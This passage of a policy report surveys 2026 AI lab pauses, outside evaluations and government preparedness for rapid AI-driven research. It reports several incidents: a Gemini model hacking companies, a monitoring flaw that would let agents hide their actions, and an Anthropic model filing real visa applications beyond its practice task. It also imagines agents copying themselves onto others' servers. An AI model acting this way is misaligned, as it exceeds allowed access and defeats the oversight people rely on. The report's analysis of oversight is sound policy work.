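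Anthropic's delay from November to January came closest to the older idea of pausing before something goes wrong. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says*, and Amodei said the delay would continue if he was not satisfied by January.

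He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new advanced model to help build its successors. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, roughly one every six weeks. If each model helps build the next, a 14-day wait lengthens that cycle by at most a third, while a wait of 60 to 90 days could more than double it. Both effects would be smaller in practice because Anthropic can keep using older models during the wait.

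None of these stops was long enough for a legislature to act, but they gave engineers time to repair known faults.

### How much outsiders could check

Almost everything known about these pauses comes from the companies that made them. Their accounts are detailed and sometimes unflattering, and they show that a company can stop profitable work within days when it thinks its systems are unsafe. Readers can't tell from them how often managers considered a pause and decided against it, because no company publishes those decisions. The accounts also provide little evidence about a pause that would last a year or let a rival take the lead, since nobody has tried one.

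Companies also do not always report incidents promptly. According to KTVU's list of incidents, Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies in May, and only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

Independent evaluators had more access than before, but on the companies' terms. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 over ten working days to see whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research. METR was not paid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. The test was not meant to check whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds.

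METR's later investigation went much deeper, but its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defended this in the statement carried by ETV Bharat, arguing that the details would show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable fear, but METR was unsure how to interpret much of the evidence, so a second opinion would have been useful.

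METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found weaknesses at OpenAI during a pilot review. One would have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Without the review, outsiders would have had no reason to doubt that the monitoring worked.

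In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a more formal process. Models now have to pass a safety review before each stage, from isolated training to use by employees to public release. The company's safety group "may" review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI is better equipped for ongoing review than it was in July, but the process gives no outsider the power to block a model.

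### Asking for help

People inside the industry increasingly argue that companies cannot solve this alone. Employees of AI companies asked for outside help in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei's 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed embedding independent evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to embedding evaluators whatever other companies did, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

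By the end of November the companies had carried out only part of this. Anthropic agreed in October to have METR assess its models and safety practices. McCandlish said that the investigation published in November had begun earlier and was separate from the pledge, so it should not count as the pledge's first result. OpenAI's pilot review shows that it can let evaluators in, but falls short of having them permanently inside the company.

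The companies cite competition as the reason they are reluctant to go further. A rival that continued at the pace Anthropic measured would make about as much progress in six weeks as used to take eleven. OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, that the September pause had come at "a real competitive cost" and that it did not know whether other companies followed comparable standards. Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic raised a record $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, and Global News reports that they fell below the offer price within days. Amodei still rejects a complete stop, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

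OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, which companies could relax as safety methods improved. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. At the first, the main question would be whether people can still monitor the model. To measure capability, OpenAI favours perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each of N correct tokens, then

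perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and a better predictor has a lower perplexity. But companies divide text into tokens differently. If a second model predicts the same text equally well but uses tokens twice as long, it gives each correct token a probability of 1/64 and has a perplexity of 64. Engineers can correct for this, but they would also have to agree on the test text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI published, and OpenAI's proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

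Some people see these appeals as self-serving. When Amodei called in June for mandatory tests and for government powers to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing. The suspicion has some basis, since a limit on new capabilities protects whoever is ahead when it takes effect, and a large company can afford compliance staff that a new one cannot. A company that warns its product may soon be dangerously powerful is also telling investors that the product is powerful.

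But a company can benefit from a rule that is also needed, as DuPont did from the ozone treaty. Companies also commit real resources. For example, OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as what it monitors. Inspectors with access to every company's records would help to identify companies that want only publicity, because those companies would have little reason to accept inspection.

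### Outside grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, it collected evidence on 35 indicators for eight companies from public documents and a questionnaire. Eight independent experts graded the companies in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five were in the D range. No company scored above a D in existential safety, which includes plans for controlling superintelligence. A reviewer for the previous edition had written that none of the companies had anything like a coherent, actionable plan.

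The grades depend on a small panel's judgement and on what companies choose to disclose, so a secretive company with good practices would do badly. The institute's position probably influences which indicators it includes. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that grades companies' risk management, used a different method in 2025 and reached a similar verdict. Anthropic scored highest, at 35%.

Both assessments came before Anthropic's rewrite, Astra and the pauses. New evaluators and safety reviews might raise a company's grade today, and the withdrawn pledge might lower it. The finding about superintelligence would be harder to change. OpenAI itself wrote in November that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. OpenAI's proposed remedy still depends on a measure that companies cannot yet compare and on limits that nobody has the authority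 to enforce.

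## What governments have prepared so far

In October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which described the idea of an intelligence explosion. The report agreed with industry experts that general AI, able to match people across the full range of intellectual tasks, was at least decades away. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy" because the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. These were to address the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems and to fund long-term research. The report also asked companies to keep the government informed of progress, including any milestones that might be close.

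This argument for standing capacity applies to any measure that would help whether AI advances slowly or quickly. It doesn't cover measures that would be valuable in one case but burdensome in the other, such as a limit on training runs. It also depends on officials learning about milestones in time, and the drafters requested that information but did not require it.

Official language changed over the next decade. In its 2021 AI strategy, the British government said it took seriously the long-term risk of general AI with the wrong goals. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report very large training runs, and he listed AI evading human control among the dangers. Days later, 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged in the Bletchley Declaration that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. By the end of 2025 Congress had put the term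 "artificial general intelligence" into a defence statute.

### What advocates of preparation ask for

Chan and colleagues say governments should prioritize finding out how far companies have automated AI research, developing ways to pace and constrain an intelligence explosion, and preparing society to adapt to one. These priorities are a useful standard for judging what governments have done, but the people who proposed them want governments to act. Some of them work at AI companies, which would have to obey the rules but might also welcome rules that bind their rivals.

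For the first priority, companies would report what share of research contributions AI produces, how quickly their algorithms are becoming more efficient, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI workers. Economists need the spending figures to estimate r. For the second, governments could limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period, arrange with data centres to pause particular AI research jobs, or require companies to test research systems on networks cut off from the internet. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one. The third priority includes emergency plans, better medical defences, and safeguards on the government's own use of AI.

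Three further questions help to compare existing measures: does the measure concern AI beyond today's systems, does anyone have to obey it, and what happens if a system crosses a threshold?

### A Pentagon committee on general AI

In Section 1535 of the 2026 defence authorisation act, Congress told the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee must write policy for systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including systems that approach or achieve general AI. It must also forecast how such systems might arise, study what adversaries are doing, and consider how people could override AI in military operations. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, with the unclassified part open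 to the public, and the committee ends in December 2027.

The committee has a broad mandate but few resources. The statute does not define general AI, as Lawfare notes. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) points out that Congress gave the committee no dedicated staff or budget. Its members are among the busiest officials in the Pentagon and may delegate the work to subordinates with less authority. They have to meet only once every three months, so they might meet three or four times before the report is due. As of 30 June 2026, no public document showed whether the committee existed, although the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce it.

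Basumallik and colleagues still think the committee could be useful, because similar committees have prompted the Pentagon to act on software and autonomous systems. In March Senator Jim Banks asked the Pentagon for a briefing on its plans. But the committee plans only for the military's use of AI and the threat from adversaries. The statute gives it no power over the companies that might set off an intelligence explosion, and sets no threshold at which anyone must act.

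In another section of the same act, Congress ordered the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing AI models. The method is due in June 2027 and the first assessments of major systems in January 2028, about two years after the act passed. If the length of tasks that AI can do kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 64-fold over those two years. The assessments cover only systems with at least 500 users a year and exclude those still in research. Basumallik and colleagues observe that some of the most powerful systems might have only a few users.

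### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allowed. He also asked for a federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. In this usage an ordinary chatbot is super intelligence, so the new federal bodies with that term in their names are not necessarily planning for machines that outperform the best humans.

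On the same day, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the arrangement. The text quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* mentions cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems, but not automated AI research. The signatories added that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

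Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. The companies have since set dates. In early December, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that they had promised to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and wanted the board committees to meet by 31 January 2027.

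In a June executive order, Trump requested a month of access to advanced models before publication, down from 90 days in a draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). PPC Land reports that he had delayed signing the stricter draft after objections from industry figures, including David Sacks, his former AI adviser. The order gives officials some visibility, but because the month is counted back from publication, a company could use a model to speed up its own research for months before officials get access.

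In early October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027. It has committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and Sacks leads its study of the risks (CNA, *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*). The study covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

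The Force's most concrete work so far concerns incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one that Anthropic disclosed in October. The company had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. In May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. The Force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, to design a process for doing so.

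By 12 November Michael could report progress on national standards for these disclosures, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. AI companies had often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Faster reports would help a government notice that it was losing control of a system. But they would reveal little about an intelligence explosion that caused no incident, because the company would have nothing to report even if its research were going ten times as fast.

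### The administration's case against slowing down

Trump has said the United States has "a very big lead" in AI and will keep it. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called warnings about existential risk alarmist and said AI companies themselves must accept responsibility, according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. In a January 2026 memo on military AI, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

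The reasoning behind these statements is coherent. American intelligence agencies believe that China aims to overtake the United States in AI by 2030. If the United States slows down and China doesn't, the most powerful systems will still be built, but a rival that Americans cannot vote out or sue will control them. The United States would lose its lead by holding back, and nobody would be safer. Officials also have some reason to doubt that a rival would reciprocate, because nuclear control failed in 1946.

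How much a country would lose by pausing depends on the size of its lead and what that lead is worth. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, some assessments put openly available Chinese models three to six months behind the best American ones, while Epoch AI puts them closer to seven. A six-month pause could use up most of that lead. But the article considers a lead of a few months almost meaningless in military terms, because armed forces take years to absorb a new technology. If so, a pause of a few weeks would barely weaken a country's military position.

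An intelligence explosion would make a small lead more valuable. If research were going ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Someone who expects an explosion therefore has the strongest reason to protect a small lead, and also the most reason to worry about losing control of the explosion. Bessent can't easily use the prospect of an explosion to justify protecting a lead while dismissing the risk of losing control.

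The administration also faces opposition at home. Senator Richard Blumenthal said that the Pentagon was good at assessing risks but had so far declined to assess this one, according to Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*. He added that an out-of-control AI could damage the Pentagon's systems as easily as anyone else's.

### State laws and the next Congress

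California requires more information from AI developers than the federal government does. Under a law in force since January 2026, large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the office regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and allows 72 hours for incident reports. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law.

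These duties are binding and cover some of what companies do internally. But Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either cover internal AI research inadequately or do not specify which indicators to report. California's definition of an incident is also narrow. It includes a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so a similar one would have to qualify as that kind of deception.

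Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research is a good test of what the California law adds. Anthropic has told investors that it may soon cross this threshold. If it does, the law requires it to do what its published framework promises. But Anthropic wrote that framework and can revise it as long as it publishes its reasons. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, compared with the roughly $81 billion Anthropic raised when it listed its shares.

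The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). In the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have proposed the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The original text would have barred states from setting their own requirements for transparency, audits and incident reports. In November, Trahan published an outline that would preserve stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

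A threshold based on computing power is easy to check but becomes less strict over time. If software efficiency triples every year, as it has recently, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about two years. The law would still cover the leading companies because they keep training larger models, but smaller developers could reach the same capability without crossing the threshold. In a software explosion, the size of a training run would also be a poor guide to how fast AI was improving.

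In November 2026 Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists proposals ranging from compulsory kill switches to a ban on superintelligence.

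This is more public attention than the research on disaster spending would suggest, though much of it may be about electricity bills and land. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. Trump can veto whatever Congress passes, so binding federal rules in 2027 are possible but far from certain. At a panel in December, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, a Republican, objected to another federal proposal that would block state laws for three years, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

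### Europe, Britain, China and the United Nations

The European Union has the strongest legal powers over advanced models. Its AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. A voluntary code helps companies comply, and those that follow it must always assess four risks, including loss of control.

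The Commission can therefore order a dangerous model off the market, a power that no American agency clearly has. But this power applies only to the European market. The Act largely exempts research done before a company releases a model, and lawyers disagree about how far it covers systems used only inside a company. If a laboratory in California automated its own research and released nothing, the Commission might have little to order off the market.

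Britain has chosen to build technical expertise rather than legal powers. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests leading models, often before release, and studies how people could lose control of AI. Companies cooperate voluntarily, and the institute cannot block a release. Since 2024, ministers have talked about a law for the most advanced models, but the government's September 2026 update on its AI plans listed no such bill. A week later, a parliamentary committee called for one.

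China's government says that AI should develop under human control and that countries should govern it together, with the United Nations at the centre. In 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, to be based in Shanghai. An official but non-binding safety framework published that September warns that humans could lose control of advanced systems. China's binding rules mostly concern systems already in use, such as those that generate text and images for the public.

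In 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, but the agreement doesn't limit what either country builds. Chan and colleagues recommend sharing information about incidents to reduce the risk of war, and such a channel would have helped the players in RAND's game when they couldn't tell a rogue AI from a Chinese attack.

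In 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel of 40 experts, who summarise the evidence on AI, and an annual global dialogue for governments. Neither can make rules. That year a group of experts also reported to a council of former presidents of the Assembly on how to govern the transition to general AI. They proposed a special session of the Assembly, an observatory to watch for early signs, a system for certifying safe systems, an international convention, and a study of whether to create a UN agency. These proposals address all three of Chan and colleagues' priorities, but governments have no obligation to adopt any of them.

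| Measure | Concerns AI beyond today's? | Binding? | If a threshold is crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon steering committee | yes, names general AI | on the Pentagon | no response specified |
| White House accord | not explicitly | no | companies fix problems that they or their auditors find |
| California's law | partly, through internal use and loss of control | yes | company reports incidents and follows its own framework |
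| EU AI Act | partly, through systemic risk | yes | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| UK AI Security Institute | yes, in its research | no | institute advises ministers and companies |
| US–China incident channel | not explicitly | no | governments inform each other |
| UN panel and dialogue | can discuss it | no | no response specified |

### Emergency plans

Suppose a company told the White House tonight that thousands of its AI agents were copying themselves onto other people's servers. Officials would have to judge whether the report was true and find out which data centres were involved. Someone would need the authority to shut those centres down. Officials would also have to warn banks and hospitals, and quickly tell Beijing that this was not an American attack. If the agents could read email, officials might have to do all this without it.

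Governments have started on parts of such a plan. Hoefer reports that in October 2026 three US agencies, for technical standards, electronic spying and cybersecurity, issued voluntary guidance on how developers can prepare for and handle incidents during training. Clayton's formal duties include developing "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. China added AI risks to its national emergency plan in 2025.

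None of this is a published plan setting out who would make decisions in a loss of control, and under what authority. A secret plan may exist, and there are good reasons not to describe it where an AI system could read it. But data centre operators, telephone companies and hospitals would have to carry out much of any plan, and they cannot rehearse one they have not seen. Data centre operators would at least know their own part if governments agreed with them in advance on the procedures Chan and colleagues recommend.

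A compulsory kill switch would help only while the developer still controls the machines running the system. Chan and colleagues worry about systems that keep operating outside their developer's infrastructure. In that case, governments would depend on many companies cooperating at once. In the United States, that cooperation relies partly on a 2015 law that protects businesses when they share information about cyberattacks. As of mid-November, the law was due to expire within weeks.

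### Governments' own use of AI

If events speed up, officials will need AI to keep pace. The Pentagon has moved quickly to adopt it. The department made use of its GenAI.mil platform mandatory and sent technical experts into operational units to fit AI into their work, according to Collins (2026) in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*. In June Trump gave defence and intelligence leaders 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so they could adopt the most advanced models quickly.

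Oversight has lagged behind. An audit by Congress's watchdog found that the office the Pentagon put in charge of the responsible use of AI in 2022 had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). People hired for the seven vacant posts would help check whether a commander's AI adviser was reliable.

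Good tools do not ensure that anyone acts on their results. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a trial in which a tax department used AI to detect fraud. The system identified fake firms, and inspectors confirmed that they did not exist, but the department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for handling the results. Governments could respond to an early warning of an intelligence explosion just as slowly and inconsistently, for the same reason.

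Weiss and Lindop (2025), in *Leviathan meets the singularity*, think that governments need a redesign as well as better software. They compare technological acceleration to an aircraft passing the speed of sound, which required a new wing shape. As a thought experiment, they suggest that officials ask "What would AGI do?", because AGI would not be bound by existing departments. The exercise might help with an AI emergency, which would involve defence, energy and telecommunications at the same time. It is less useful for questions such as how many jobs to protect, because people want different things and greater intelligence can't settle that disagreement.

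### The planner might not stay the same

All these measures depend on today's states still being there to carry them out. Bullock and colleagues question whether they will be. They draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that free societies occupy a narrow corridor in which the state is strong enough to enforce the law and society is strong enough to restrain the state. A state that becomes too strong is a "despotic Leviathan", and one that becomes too weak to protect anyone is an "absent Leviathan". General AI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction.

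One way AI could concentrate power is by replacing officials who use their own judgement. Civil servants, police officers and soldiers decide how to apply rules to particular people, and they sometimes refuse orders they think unlawful. A ruler who wants to ignore an election needs many of them to cooperate. If AI does their work, the ruler may need only the few people who control the system. This could happen without a coup, because each agency might automate its work simply to save money.

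The structure of government could change too. A citizen can argue with a caseworker about a decision, and a court can ask for the caseworker's reasons. If a single AI system made all the decisions instead, power would move to whoever designs it, and one mistake would affect everyone at once. Democratic feedback could also weaken because interest groups could use AI to write public comments, although officials could use it to read millions of them.

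The opposite danger is that companies or private groups will have better AI than their government, which may let them evade its laws or provide services that people trust more than the government's. A state that buys its AI from a few firms also depends on them, and in February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed the terms of a contract. Such a state would be regulating its own suppliers, and might know less than they do about the system it uses to supervise them.

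Bullock and colleagues propose privacy-protecting technology, new forms of public participation, and institutions in which people keep meaningful oversight of AI. Human review preserves liberty partly because it is slow, but that slowness would also leave a government behind during an intelligence explosion. They describe possible mechanisms without estimating how likely each one is. They also acknowledge that governments and firms usually adopt new technology slowly, which would give citizens time to object. Still, a plan that relies on today's courts and civil service should include a way to keep them independent.

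### Relying on existing law

Some officials and lawyers think governments need few new institutions for AI. Existing agencies already enforce laws against fraud, hacking, dangerous products and discrimination, whatever tool the offender uses. Agencies can act as problems appear, whereas a new statute might be outdated by the time it takes effect. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience supports a version of this view, although they also want governments to hire more technical experts.

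The US Department of Justice announced its own task force in November 2026 to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Clayton has said that the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission would deal with any wrongdoing. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, argues that self-regulation can work if the industry collaborates with the government and others.

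Old laws have already produced useful information. Anthropic's warning about its threshold came in a stock-market filing, where American companies that sell shares to the public have had to describe serious risks since the 1930s. If Anthropic had chosen to stay private, it could have withheld the warning.

Enforcement after the fact also requires an identifiable harm, a defendant the court can punish and enough time for the court to act. These conditions hold for most misuse of present systems. They might not hold if the defendant were a company weeks away from superintelligence, and a fine would not restore control of a system that had escaped.

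Biden's 2023 executive order on AI shows that a president can quickly adapt old powers to a new technology, but that the next president can easily undo the result. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant for military supplies, to make developers report large training runs, so it did not need a vote in Congress. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.
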